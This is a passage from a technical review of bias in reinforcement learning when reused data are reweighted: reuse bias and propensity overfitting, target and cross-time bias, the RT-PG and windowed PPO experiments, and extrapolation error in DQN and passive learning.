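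In general, the reuse bias has no upper limit. Ying and colleagues construct a single decision with a huge number of actions, few of which give a reward, and a uniform old policy. If the buffer contains rewarded actions, the learner puts all its probability on them, which makes their weights enormous. Suppose there are a million actions, one in a thousand gives a reward of 1, and the buffer holds ten samples. The estimated return then averages about 1,000, while the true return averages 0.011 and the best possible return is 1. This example does not support Ying and colleagues' inference that reuse bias damages the learned policy, because the learner finds an optimal policy whenever the buffer contains a rewarded action. The true return is low only because 99 per cent of buffers contain none.

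Two bounds limit the error with high probability when returns lie between 0 and 1. For a set of N policies, n independent trajectories and a largest possible weight w_max, the first is

|reuse error| ≤ w_max · √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. It shrinks as the buffer grows, but N is astronomical for a neural network. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has ln N of about 11 million, so the bound says nothing until the buffer holds over five million trajectories, multiplied by w_max².

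The second bound holds for any set of policies, however large:

|reuse error| ≤ √((n · KL + ln(n²/δ))/(n − 1)) + (1/n) · Σᵢ |1 − w(τᵢ)|

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the old one over whole trajectories. As n grows, the bound approaches √KL plus the average distance of the recorded weights from 1, and more data of the same kind does not remove either term. Because this is only an upper bound, the error could still fall to zero, but Ying and colleagues also construct a case in which the error is 1 for every finite buffer.

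A policy that memorises its data gives a similar result. Suppose each sample's situation never recurs, and that in every situation each of two actions gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The old policy chose each action with equal probability. The new policy repeats each recorded action that was rewarded, takes the other action where the recorded one was not, and chooses with equal probability everywhere else. Every rewarded sample then has a weight of 2 and every unrewarded sample a weight of 0, so the estimate averages 1 however many samples the buffer holds, while the true value is 0.5. The KL term is zero because the recorded situations never come up again, but the second term is 1.

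### A test in grid worlds

Ying and colleagues measured the bias in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that an agent learns to cross. They filled a buffer with 30, 40 or 50 trajectories, trained a small neural network to maximise the weighted estimate on that buffer, and compared the estimate with the network's true return. They repeated each test with 50 random seeds.

They also tried a remedy, Bias-Regularized Importance Sampling (BIRIS), which adds a multiple of the second term of their bound, the average |1 − w(τᵢ)|, to the training loss. They left out the KL term because estimates of it from the same buffer could also be biased. The table gives the reuse bias divided by the true return.

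| Grid and buffer size | Full weights | Self-normalised weights | Full weights with BIRIS | Self-normalised with BIRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, 30 trajectories | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 8×8, 30 trajectories | 2.04 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 16×16, 30 trajectories | 19.04 | 5.75 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 16×16, 50 trajectories | 13.40 | 4.65 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With full weights, the estimate of the policy's return on the 8×8 grid is therefore about three times the true value. The figures for the largest grid are erratic, with a value of 80.62 at 40 trajectories, so they are stronger evidence of a large bias than of how the bias changes with buffer size.

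The evidence that BIRIS also produces better policies is weaker. Ying and colleagues added a single-action version of the penalty to Soft Actor-Critic and TD3, two standard algorithms for controlling simulated robots, and ran each ten times on five tasks. Average scores rose in seven of the ten comparisons, fell slightly in one and stayed at the maximum in two. Every gain was smaller than the unmodified algorithm's standard deviation between runs. The penalty also keeps the policy near its data, which can help for reasons other than reducing reuse bias.

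### Propensity overfitting

People who train advertising and recommendation systems from logs met a form of this problem earlier. For them, a recorded action's propensity is the probability that the old policy gave it. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes "propensity overfitting", in which a learner improves its estimated performance by changing the sum of the weights instead of finding better actions.

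In their example, the input is a number from 1 to k and the system must answer with a number from 1 to k. In terms of rewards, a matching answer earns 2 and any other answer earns 1. The old policy answered at random. If no input occurs twice in the log, a new policy can repeat every recorded answer, which gives each sample a weight of k. For k = 1,000, the estimated reward is then at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2.

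Subtracting 2 from every reward does not change which policy is best, but it reverses the learner's behaviour. A match now earns 0 and any other answer earns −1. A policy that avoids every recorded answer has weights of zero, so its estimate is 0, the same as the perfect policy's.

The average weight offers a check, because its expected value is 1 for any fixed policy. Swaminathan and Joachims turned four labelled data sets into simulated logs and trained policies on them with capped weights and a penalty on variance. The trained policy's average uncapped weight was between 0 and 0.27 when every loss was positive, and between 1.2 and 5.4 when every loss was negative. On one data set with 22 labels per item, the policy got 17.3 labels wrong with positive losses and 2.2 with negative losses, although the two sets of losses differed only by a constant. With self-normalised weights, the average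 weight stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 on all four data sets, and the policy got about 2.1 labels wrong with either set of losses.

Self-normalisation helps here because multiplying all the weights by the same factor no longer changes the estimate. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes that earlier work recast this division for training as subtracting a constant from the rewards, which a learner can do in small batches. Neither version removes all the reuse bias. In the memorising example, only the rewarded samples have weights above zero, so the self-normalised estimate is still 1, while the true value is 0.5. This is consistent with the MiniGrid results, where self-normalisation reduced the bias but left much of it.

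### Reusing the data from a search

In simulation optimisation, engineers search for the best design of a system, such as a factory layout, by running random simulations of many candidates. A ranking-and-selection procedure then picks the best candidate with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that the list of candidates was fixed in advance, but engineers may want to reuse the simulations from the search that produced the list.

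Eckman and Henderson (2016), in *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection After Search*, designed a search to make this reuse as harmful as possible. If the truly best candidate so far also looks best, the search adds a better one; otherwise it adds a worse one. The truly best candidate therefore often has unlucky results. They tested four procedures, each with a nominal 95 per cent chance of a correct selection, on lists of 10 to 1,000 candidates. The actual chance fell as low as 75 per cent for one procedure and 50 per cent for another, but stayed above 95 per cent for the two more cautious ones.

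Their search needs to know each candidate's true performance, so these figures describe a bad case, not a typical one. But the mechanism differs from winner-picking. The data are misleading because of how the search chose what to try next, even though each simulation was independent when it ran. The 2018 journal article *Reusing Search Data in Ranking and Selection* questions the guarantees of established procedures that reuse search data.

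### Target bias and cross-time bias

A policy-gradient learner that reuses old trajectories estimates the gradient at its current policy from samples that helped produce that policy, so the estimate can remain biased even with importance weights. Eckman and Feng (2018), in *Green Simulation Optimization Using Likelihood Ratio Estimators*, drew attention to this problem in simulation. Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling*, derived the bias for reinforcement learning and proved that it becomes negligible in the long run under their assumptions. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, separated two sources of bias, both of which can be seen within two iterations.

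The learner starts with parameters θ₁ and records a trajectory τ₁. It uses τ₁ to compute new parameters θ₂, and then records τ₂ with the new policy. Write g(τ; θ) for the gradient estimate at θ from a single trajectory. Giving the two trajectories equal shares, the estimate at θ₂ is

½ · [P(τ₁ | θ₂)/P(τ₁ | θ₁)] · g(τ₁; θ₂) + ½ · g(τ₂; θ₂)

The second term is unbiased, because the learner drew τ₂ after fixing θ₂. The first would be unbiased if, given θ₂, the trajectory τ₁ still had the distribution P(τ | θ₁). But θ₂ contains information about τ₁. If the update made left turns more likely, for instance, τ₁ probably contained a left turn that went well. The denominator therefore no longer matches the distribution of τ₁, and the two do not cancel. Montenegro and colleagues call the result target bias, the gradient counterpart of reuse bias.

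Target bias disappears if the learner evaluates the gradient at parameters θ̄ chosen independently of the whole history, even though θ₂ still depends on τ₁. For any given θ₂, the weighted term from τ₂ averages to the gradient at θ̄, so averaging over θ₂ as well gives the same gradient.

The balance heuristic adds a second bias, even for an independent θ̄. Its estimate from the two trajectories is

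P(τ₁ | θ̄) · g(τ₁; θ̄)/[P(τ₁ | θ₁) + P(τ₁ | θ₂)] + P(τ₂ | θ̄) · g(τ₂; θ̄)/[P(τ₂ | θ₁) + P(τ₂ | θ₂)]

If θ₁ and θ₂ were fixed, each possible trajectory would contribute a share P(τ | θ₁)/[P(τ | θ₁) + P(τ | θ₂)] through the first term and the rest through the second, so the shares would add up to 1. But the first term's denominator contains θ₂, which is set after the learner draws τ₁ and depends on it. The shares then no longer add up to 1, which causes what Montenegro and colleagues call cross-time bias.

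The balance heuristic can bias a value estimate when one policy was trained on the samples being reweighted, as an example with two actions shows. Every action has a reward of 1, so every policy has a value of 1. The first policy chooses evenly, and the second repeats the first recorded action 90 per cent of the time. The target policy, fixed in advance, also chooses evenly. The heuristic weights each sample by the target's probability of the action divided by the sum of the two policies' probabilities. The first sample therefore contributes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357. The second contributes 0.357 with probability 0.9 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833 with probability 0.1, or 0.405 on average. The total averages 0.76 instead of 1. Dividing the target's probability by that of the policy that produced each sample, then taking the plain average, gives an estimate that averages exactly 1. The balance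 heuristic's protection against extreme weights can therefore introduce a bias that its usual variance analysis leaves out.

Montenegro and colleagues write that cross-time bias seems hard to quantify or control, so they avoid it. Their estimator gives each iteration a constant share and replaces each weight w by

1/[(1 − λ)/w + λ]

which cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 9 becomes 5. This introduces a bias of its own, but λ controls its size. The estimator also needs each trajectory's probability only under the policy that produced it and the current one, so the learner does not have to store all the old policies. Target bias remains.

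### Why adaptively collected averages are too low

Adaptive collection also biases unweighted averages, but in the opposite direction. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) studies an experimenter who repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample next. It proves that each option's average result is too low in expectation, or unbiased, under two conditions. A higher average must never make the experimenter less likely to sample that option again, and when an option is not chosen, its results must not affect which of the others is chosen. Many standard algorithms meet both conditions.

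This happens because the experimenter samples an option again if it starts with lucky results, and the new results pull its average back towards the truth. The experimenter tends to drop an option that starts with unlucky results, so its average stays low.

In their simplest example, the experimenter samples two options once each, then samples the one with the better result again, choosing the first option if they tie. If each option pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, each option's average has an expected value of 0.4375, but the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875. The average is biased downward for an option named in advance and upward for whichever option looks best afterwards. A learner that collects data adaptively and then optimises on it can therefore have both biases in the same data.

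Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of the downward bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1, which gives rarely sampled options a bonus. Measured in standard errors, the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T) over T rounds, or much faster if the option is the single best one. For two options that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, their leading-order formula gives a small bias of about 0.07 standard errors after a thousand rounds, and still 0.05 after a million. More exploration reduces the bias but means sampling poor options more often.

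Importance weights can remove this downward bias. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, prove that a doubly robust estimate is unbiased for a target fixed in advance if it uses the probability the algorithm gave each action at the time, and if the reward model at each step uses only earlier data. Given the history up to that step, the probability is known, so the classical proof works one step at a time. The method needs every action to have some chance of selection, which rules out UCB1 and the greedy experimenter above, since their choices are deterministic.

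Removing the bias again increases variance. In a simulation by Zhan and colleagues, an algorithm learned which of five treatments suited each of five types of patient, and the target policy gave everyone the first treatment. As the algorithm learned, it gave that treatment less and less often to the four types it did not suit, who made up 40 per cent of patients. Plain averages were well below the true value, while the doubly robust estimates were unbiased but widely scattered. Giving less influence to the observations with the largest expected variance reduced the scatter.

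### Which remedies work

Evaluating a policy on fresh data removes reuse bias completely, as the second buffer does in the proof by Ying and colleagues. If the trained policy collected the data, no weights are needed either. But the data stay fresh only until the learner uses the result to change or choose a policy. If a team compares twenty policies on one new batch and reports the best score, that score is biased again because the same data were used to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

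Sample splitting gives the same protection without new data. In the two-action example, the learner can choose a policy with the first sample and evaluate it with the second, and the estimate then averages 0.5. But each half is smaller than the full sample, so the choice and the evaluation are both noisier. With a replay buffer, the held-out trajectories must never be used in an update. Splitting is therefore useful for deciding when to stop training or which version to keep, but less useful for the updates themselves, because once a trajectory has contributed to a gradient, the next policy depends on it.

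Keeping the policy close to the old one reduces the bias but does not remove it. According to the one-step formula, halving the size of a small step halves both the reuse bias and the expected improvement. The BIRIS penalty involves a similar trade-off. The penalty has to apply to the recorded samples, as it does in BIRIS. A limit on the average change in behaviour would not help in the memorising example, because the policy changes only in the recorded situations.

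Uniform bounds don't remove the bias, but they limit the total error for every policy the learner could choose, including the one it chooses. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses such a bound to design a learner that, in effect, maximises the estimated reward minus a multiple of the estimate's standard error. This discourages policies that look good only because their estimates are noisy. The standard error comes from the same data, so propensity overfitting can distort it too.

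Montenegro and colleagues use a uniform bound to control target bias. They bound the error at every parameter setting within the distance that the learner can travel during the iterations it reuses. With N trajectories from each of ω iterations and d parameters, the error in the gradient is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

G · √(D · (d + ln(1/δ))/(N · ω))

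where G is the largest possible gradient from one trajectory and D − 1 is a limit on the chi-square divergence between any two policies. Their bound for a policy fixed in advance has the same form, so the dependence on past data costs only constants and logarithms. But both bounds grow with the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee becomes informative only after the learner has collected more than a billion trajectories.

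## How many past iterations should a policy-gradient learner reuse?

A policy-gradient learner that keeps the data from its last few iterations has more trajectories for each update, which reduces variance. But older trajectories come from more distant policies, so their importance weights vary more. Reusing trajectories the learner has already trained on also biases the gradient. In theory, the learner should reuse all its past data if its policies never drift far apart. In tests on simulated robots, a window of about four iterations gave most of the benefit, and longer windows sometimes made the learner worse.

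### When the steps shrink

Lin and colleagues study the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the parameters, so the update is smaller in directions that change behaviour a lot. Their learner estimates the gradient using B samples from each of the last K iterations and applies importance weights to the old samples.

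Their proof that the reuse bias fades in the long run requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum, such as 1/n at iteration n. The last K policies then become almost identical, so their weights approach 1 and the K batches behave like fresh samples from a single policy. The learner converges to the same set of end points as one that uses only fresh data, even if the weights compare only the action probabilities and ignore differences in how often the policies visit each state.

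The proof also needs strong assumptions. Every policy must visit every state-action pair with at least some fixed minimum probability, so no policy can stop taking a bad action entirely. The samples within an iteration must be independent, so each one is the last state and action of a separate trajectory of random length. Practical systems use the whole trajectory. Lin and colleagues also kept the step size fixed in their own tests with neural networks.

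The theorem also promises less than one might expect from K times as much data. Close to the end point, the variance of the parameters is proportional to the step size and depends on a noise term of the form

(1/B) · Σ₁ + (1/(KB)) · Σ₂

Here Σ₁ is the noise from the gradient samples, and Σ₂ is the extra noise from estimating the Fisher matrix. Only Σ₂ shrinks as K grows. With K = 4, a lucky trajectory contributes to four successive updates at a quarter of the weight each. The policy hardly moves between those updates, so the trajectory's total influence is the same as in one update at full weight. An ordinary policy gradient has no Fisher matrix to estimate, so Σ₂ is zero, and by this formula reuse would not improve its final accuracy.

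Reuse can still speed up early learning. Lin and colleagues tested it on a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, collecting four new trajectories per iteration and averaging the results over 50 runs. Learning became faster and smoother as K rose from 1 to 10, 50 and 100. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the scatter that remains after a very long run with shrinking steps.

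### The RT-PG algorithm

RT-PG ("Reusing Trajectories – Policy Gradient"), an algorithm by Montenegro and colleagues, has a guarantee for a finite number of trajectories. At each iteration, it collects N new trajectories, adds those from the previous ω − 1 iterations, and gives each of the ω iterations an equal share in the gradient estimate. It then takes a step of fixed size.

To limit the importance weights, RT-PG uses the correction described earlier, a power mean (here the weighted harmonic mean) of the weight w and 1:

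1/[(1 − λ)/w + λ]

With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10. Truncation at 10 would leave a weight of 9 unchanged, but the power mean lowers it to 5. It moves every weight towards 1, and the largest weights move the most.

The best λ falls as data accumulate. For a target policy fixed in advance, the analysis sets

λ = √(4(d · ln 6 + ln(1/δ))/(3DNω))

where d is the number of parameters, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and D − 1 is the largest chi-square divergence between any two policies. With ten parameters, D = 10, δ = 0.05 and 320 trajectories in the window, λ is about 0.09 and the cap is about 11. A hundred times as many trajectories would raise the cap to about 107. More data reduce the variance, so the learner can afford larger weights and accept less bias.

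With this choice, the error of the gradient estimate shrinks as 1/√(Nω), where Nω is the number of trajectories in the window, old and new. Without reuse, it would shrink as 1/√N. Quadrupling the window therefore halves the bound on the error, just as quadrupling the number of new trajectories would. The uniform bound described earlier extends this result to the policy trained on those same trajectories, with extra constant and logarithmic factors.

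### From ε⁻² to ε⁻¹ trajectories

The usual goal in this theory is a policy whose squared gradient is at most ε on average. At such a policy, no small change in the parameters would raise the return much, although a very different policy might still be better. Ordinary policy-gradient methods need on the order of ε⁻² trajectories to find one. Methods that store past gradients instead of trajectories have reduced this to ε^(−3/2). Ignoring logarithmic factors, RT-PG needs about ε⁻²/ω with a fixed window of ω iterations and about ε⁻¹ if it reuses everything. For ε = 0.01, ε⁻², ε^(−3/2) and ε⁻¹ are 10,000, 1,000 and 100, but each is multiplied by constants that differ between methods.

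The improvement comes from smaller batches. RT-PG needs on the order of 1/ε updates whatever the window size, and the squared error of its gradient estimates must average about ε over the run. If each estimate used only new data, each update would need about 1/ε trajectories, for a total of about ε⁻². Reusing data from a window of ω iterations reduces the batch size by a factor of ω. With full reuse and N new trajectories per iteration, the squared error at iteration k is proportional to 1/(Nk), which averages roughly (ln K)/(NK) over K iterations. The later gradients are accurate enough to compensate for the noisy early ones, so N need not grow as ε shrinks.

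Montenegro and colleagues tested a practical version of RT-PG on the cart-and-pole task. Because D is unknown in practice, this version estimates how far each old policy is from the current one and gives distant policies less influence. The theorem does not cover this version, because the shares now depend on the data. The researchers compared it with GPOMDP, a standard method that uses only new data, and gave both methods 32 trajectories per update. With windows of 2, 4 and 8, GPOMDP needed 2.1, 3.7 and 6.5 times as many new trajectories to match RT-PG, so old trajectories were almost as useful as new ones on this task. But for the same number of new trajectories, RT-PG with a window of 8 took 50 seconds to run and GPOMDP took 12.5, because RT-PG made eight times as many updates.

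On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot with a neural network, RT-PG did better than most alternatives, including plain importance weights. The balance heuristic did about as well, so its cross-time bias did not visibly hurt performance there.

### Long sequences and billions of parameters

The guarantee depends on the limit D holding over whole trajectories for every pair of policies the learner could represent, including the untrained policy and the fully trained one. If D is moderate, data from any policy are informative about every other policy. By the same kind of uniform bound, a learner could then collect on the order of G²Dd/ε trajectories from its first policy, where G is the largest possible gradient from one trajectory, and finish training without acting again. In most real tasks this would not work, because an untrained agent's data contain too little information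 about what a competent agent would do.

Long trajectories make D enormous. For the two coins that differ by five percentage points, the expected squared weight was about 21,000 after 1,000 steps and would be about 10⁴³ after 10,000. The number of trajectories in the bound is proportional to D, so the guarantee becomes useless long before D gets that large. Even a slight average change per token can compound in the same way over the thousands of choices a language model makes in a long answer. A short window helps in practice because it compares only policies that are a few updates apart, but the theorem's single limit D doesn't account for this.

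Full reuse also needs more data as the number of parameters, d, grows. Each batch must contain at least on the order of d/D trajectories, and the total is on the order of G²Dd/ε. With a billion parameters and D = 100, each batch needs at least about ten million trajectories. The standard bound for learning without reuse is of order ε⁻² and does not explicitly depend on d. If all other constants are ignored, RT-PG's bound is lower only when ε is below 1/(Dd), which is one in a hundred billion here. This comparison is partly unfair to RT-PG, because the variance of an ordinary gradient estimate may also grow with d.

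The dependence on d also explains why RT-PG can seem to beat a known lower bound. Earlier work proved that, in the worst case, a learner of this kind needs at least on the order of ε^(−3/2) trajectories. The problems in that proof have about 1/ε parameters, so d/ε is about ε⁻² and RT-PG's guarantee is no better than the ordinary one. The lower bound also allows importance weights with unlimited variance, which RT-PG's assumptions exclude. It is an open question whether some other method could reach ε⁻¹ without the factor d.

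Reuse may still work in large models, because the bounds describe the worst case and a network's updates may vary in far fewer directions than it has parameters. But the designer of a large model cannot use the theorem to choose how many iterations to keep.

### PPO's clipped objective

Most practical systems avoid trajectory weights. PPO weights each action separately by the ratio ρ = π(a | s)/b(a | s), where b is the policy that collected the batch, and limits the incentive to change that ratio. For each recorded action, it maximises

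min{ ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A }

where A is the advantage, κ is often 0.1 or 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose κ = 0.2 and an action has an advantage of +1. The objective rises with ρ until the policy has made the action 20 per cent more likely (ρ = 1.2), then is flat, so the gradient from this action is zero. For an advantage of −1, the gradient is zero when ρ is below 0.8. If an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, say with ρ = 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes ρ down. Once ρ is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, clipping therefore stops updates that would move it further from 1 but allows those that bring it back.

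PPO uses a separate ratio for each action and does not multiply the ratios over a trajectory, so it avoids the curse of horizon. This introduces a bias, because the ratios do not correct for differences in how often the two policies visit each state. Keeping the policies close together keeps this bias small.

### Stale advantages

Ordinary PPO discards each batch after a few passes. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro and colleagues kept the data from the last ω iterations and otherwise changed PPO as little as possible. They compared the balance heuristic with uniform weighting, which divides by the sample's probability under the policy that produced it.

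Suppose the window is 4, the current policy gives an action a probability of 0.6, and each of the three older policies gives it 0.4. With uniform weighting, the ratio is 1 for a new sample and 1.5 for an old one. The balance heuristic divides by the average probability, 0.45, so the ratio is 1.33 for both. This brings the old sample closer to the clipping range but puts the new sample outside it before the first update. In the experiments, the share of samples outside the range grew with sample age under uniform weighting but stayed about the same under the balance heuristic. The balance heuristic also gave a higher effective sample size for old data, but neither weighting consistently produced better policies.

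Both versions keep each action's advantage as it was when the agent collected the data, but that advantage depends on what the agent does next. A long stride may have a negative advantage because the early policy always fell over afterwards. Once the policy has learned to balance, the same stride may be the best choice. The ratio corrects for how often the current policy would take the stride, but not for its outdated advantage.

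The analysis makes this cost explicit. For uniform weighting, the improvement of a new policy over the current one is at least

(weighted average of the old advantages) − c₁ · (average distance from the new policy to those in the window) − c₂ · (average distance from the current policy to those in the window)

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the data. The part of PPO that chooses actions, the actor, can reduce the c₁ penalty by staying close to the policies in the window. It can do nothing about the c₂ penalty for stale advantages, because the distances between existing policies are already fixed. The only ways to lower that penalty are to shorten the window, take smaller steps in earlier iterations, or recompute the advantages, as several earlier variants of PPO do. For the balance heuristic, the corresponding penalty is a sum instead of an average, so it can only stay the same or grow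 as the window lengthens. Both results concern exact averages, so they leave out target bias and cross-time bias, which arise from finite samples.

### More data or more updates?

A larger store of data can support more updates, so a simple comparison with PPO would mix the effect of reusing old data with the effect of making more updates. Montenegro and colleagues used two main designs to separate them. In the first, minibatches stay the same size, so a window of 4 iterations allows four times as many updates per iteration, but only a quarter of each minibatch is new data. As a control, ordinary PPO makes the same number of updates by passing over its new data four times as often. In the second design, the number of updates stays the same and each minibatch is four times as large, with as much new data as in PPO and three times that amount of old data.

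They ran every version ten times on six simulated robots. The table gives the final scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2430 ± 443 | 2530 ± 137 |
| PPO, 2 times the passes | 2510 ± 556 | 2790 ± 305 |
| PPO, 4 times the passes | 682 ± 138 | 1190 ± 442 |
| PPO, 8 times the passes | 392 ± 32 | 415 ± 317 |
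| Window 4, uniform, 4 times the updates | 3740 ± 546 | 3220 ± 192 |
| Window 4, balance heuristic, 4 times the updates | 3230 ± 735 | 3110 ± 274 |
| Window 8, uniform, 8 times the updates | 3650 ± 426 | 2130 ± 195 |
| Window 8, balance heuristic, 8 times the updates | 2660 ± 815 | 2120 ± 476 |
| Window 4, uniform, same updates | 2820 ± 485 | 2810 ± 157 |
| Window 4, balance heuristic, same updates | 3810 ± 642 | 2920 ± 159 |
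| Window 8, uniform, same updates | 3030 ± 430 | 2750 ± 131 |
| Window 8, balance heuristic, same updates | 2990 ± 375 | 2910 ± 177 |

Making four times as many passes over only the newest data cut PPO's Walker2d score from 2430 to 682, while the same number of updates on data from the four most recent iterations raised it to 3740. Both learners use each sample equally often in total, but PPO makes all 80 passes over the same 512 steps before it collects new data, whereas the windowed learner spreads them over four iterations and mixes in other data. The drop is consistent with reuse bias, in which a learner that keeps optimising on one small batch fits its noise, but the study did not measure that bias directly.

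Old data also helped when the number of updates stayed the same, though the gain was often smaller. On Hopper with uniform weights, a window of 4 raised the score by 280 with the same number of updates and by 690 with four times as many. The extra updates therefore helped, but only because the learner had more data to make them on. On Walker2d, the intervals are too wide for such a comparison, and with the balance heuristic, the version with fewer updates has the higher average.

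On Hopper, the first design's score fell to 2130 with a window of 8 and uniform weights, below that of ordinary PPO. The learner made 2,560 updates per iteration instead of 320, and only eight of the 64 samples in each batch were new. With the same window but the normal number of updates and the usual amount of new data in each batch, the learner scored 2750. The failure therefore came from combining old data with many more updates and few new samples per batch, not from old data alone.

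Montenegro and colleagues also tested whether old data could replace new data. In this third design, the agent collected only 1/ω as many steps per iteration and filled the rest of its usual quota from the window. Except on Hopper with a window of 2, this helped little and usually did harm. On Walker2d with a window of 4 and uniform weights, the score was 1420, compared with 3740 in the first design. Both designs made 2.5 updates for every step of experience, and a quarter of each batch was new in both. The data in the third design were also fewer updates old. The main difference was that the third design stored 512 steps instead of 2,048, so a small store seems to do more damage here than old data.

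The authors suspect that another cause is too little data for the critic, the network that predicts returns and supplies the advantages. In the main experiments, the critic trained only on new data. Training it on the whole window did not fix the third design on the three robots they tested. In the second design, it raised Hopper's score from 2910 to 3170 at a window of 8 with the balance heuristic, but lowered a swimming robot's score from 326 to 257.

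These results suggest that RT-PG's cart and pole experiment was a favourable case for reusing old data. RT-PG replaced seven-eighths of the new trajectories with old ones and lost little performance, but it used a simple linear policy and no critic.

For PPO, a window of about 4 worked well on most of the six robots, but the best length may change during a run. With a window of 8 and the normal number of updates, Hopper learned more slowly at the start but still finished above PPO. The authors attribute the slow start to large policy changes early in training, which leave the oldest samples far from the current policy. A window that starts short and lengthens as the policy settles would suit this pattern, though the authors tested only fixed maximum lengths.

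## Do agents that learn value estimates from replay face the same trade-off?

PPO worked well with a window of about four iterations, but DQN learned from transitions up to 250,000 updates old without any importance weights. It could do so because it learns the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. For such agents, choosing the size and age of the buffer still involves a trade-off between bias and variance. But they can also badly overestimate actions that rarely appear in their data. Importance weights cannot fix this, and often the agent can discover the error only by trying those actions.

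### Q-learning and bootstrapping

DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a recorded transition with reward r and next state s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random in order to explore.

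Only the reward in this target comes from experience. The rest is the agent's own estimate, and training estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimates in the next state are 3 and 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, whichever action the old agent took next. Given s and a, r and s′ depend only on the environment, so the target doesn't depend on the old policy's probabilities and needs no weight to correct for them. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, and the buffer covers every possible transition, Q-learning converges to the correct values.

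An n-step target with n > 1 adds up n recorded rewards before it bootstraps, so it depends on actions that the old policy took along the way. It needs a correction, such as Retrace's capped weights, but many agents leave it out.

Even with one-step targets, the old policy determines which actions appear in the buffer and how often. A neural network estimates the values of rare or missing actions by generalising from similar cases, and these estimates can be wrong.

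### One overestimated action

Suppose an agent is in a state where action A always earns a reward of 1, action B always earns 0, and the episode then ends. Its log contains 990 As and ten Bs. A table with a separate estimate for each action would get both values right, but a network might estimate 1 for A and 1.2 for B, because B earns high rewards in states that look similar. The mean squared error over the log is only 0.01 × 1.2² = 0.0144, yet an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate would choose B every time and earn nothing. An error of 0.12 in every estimate would give the same mean squared error, but A's estimate would still be much higher than B's.

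In live learning, the agent picks B, receives 0, and soon fills its buffer with Bs. The estimate for B falls, and once it drops below 1 the agent returns to A. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback, because the agent collects the data that correct its mistake. In a fixed log, B remains one per cent of the data however often the agent would choose it. If the log contains no B, no data can correct the estimate of 1.2. Bootstrapping then spreads the error. A state that leads to this one gets a target of 1.2γ instead of γ, even if the log covers it thoroughly.

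Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem "extrapolation error". They point out that reweighting the data does not help if the actions the current policy favours are missing from it. Underestimating an action is a different problem, because the agent then avoids that action and can correct the error only by exploring. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a live agent can be unsafe because it explores, while an offline agent can be unsafe because it cannot check its extrapolations.

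### Two agents, one stream of data

Fujimoto and colleagues also tested how much acting in the environment matters. One agent learned to control the simulated Hopper robot while a second learned from the same buffer without adding to it. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this systematically in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 study by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement, and only that one developed adequate vision. In the 2021 experiment, an active agent played an Atari game while a passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. The agents had the same network architecture and learning rule but different random starting weights. Both used Double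 DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one network to choose the next action in the target and an older copy to value it. Training lasted 200 million steps.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 per cent of the states in the buffer on average, about as often as if both had chosen at random among four actions. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

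One plausible explanation is that each network starts with its own mistakes, and the active agent's data correct only the active agent's mistakes. To correct its own, the passive agent needs evidence about different actions, which the active agent had no reason to try.

### Bootstrapping, data or the network?

To test bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent targets computed entirely by the active agent's networks, so both agents trained on the same inputs and targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in scores shrank only slightly. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the errors but is not their main source.

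Changing the data made more difference. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. Making the game itself random, by sometimes repeating the previous action, had no such effect, presumably because it does not show what the untried actions would do. A larger buffer for the passive agent helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. Giving the passive agent extra updates on each batch made it perform worse, which rules out too little training as the cause.

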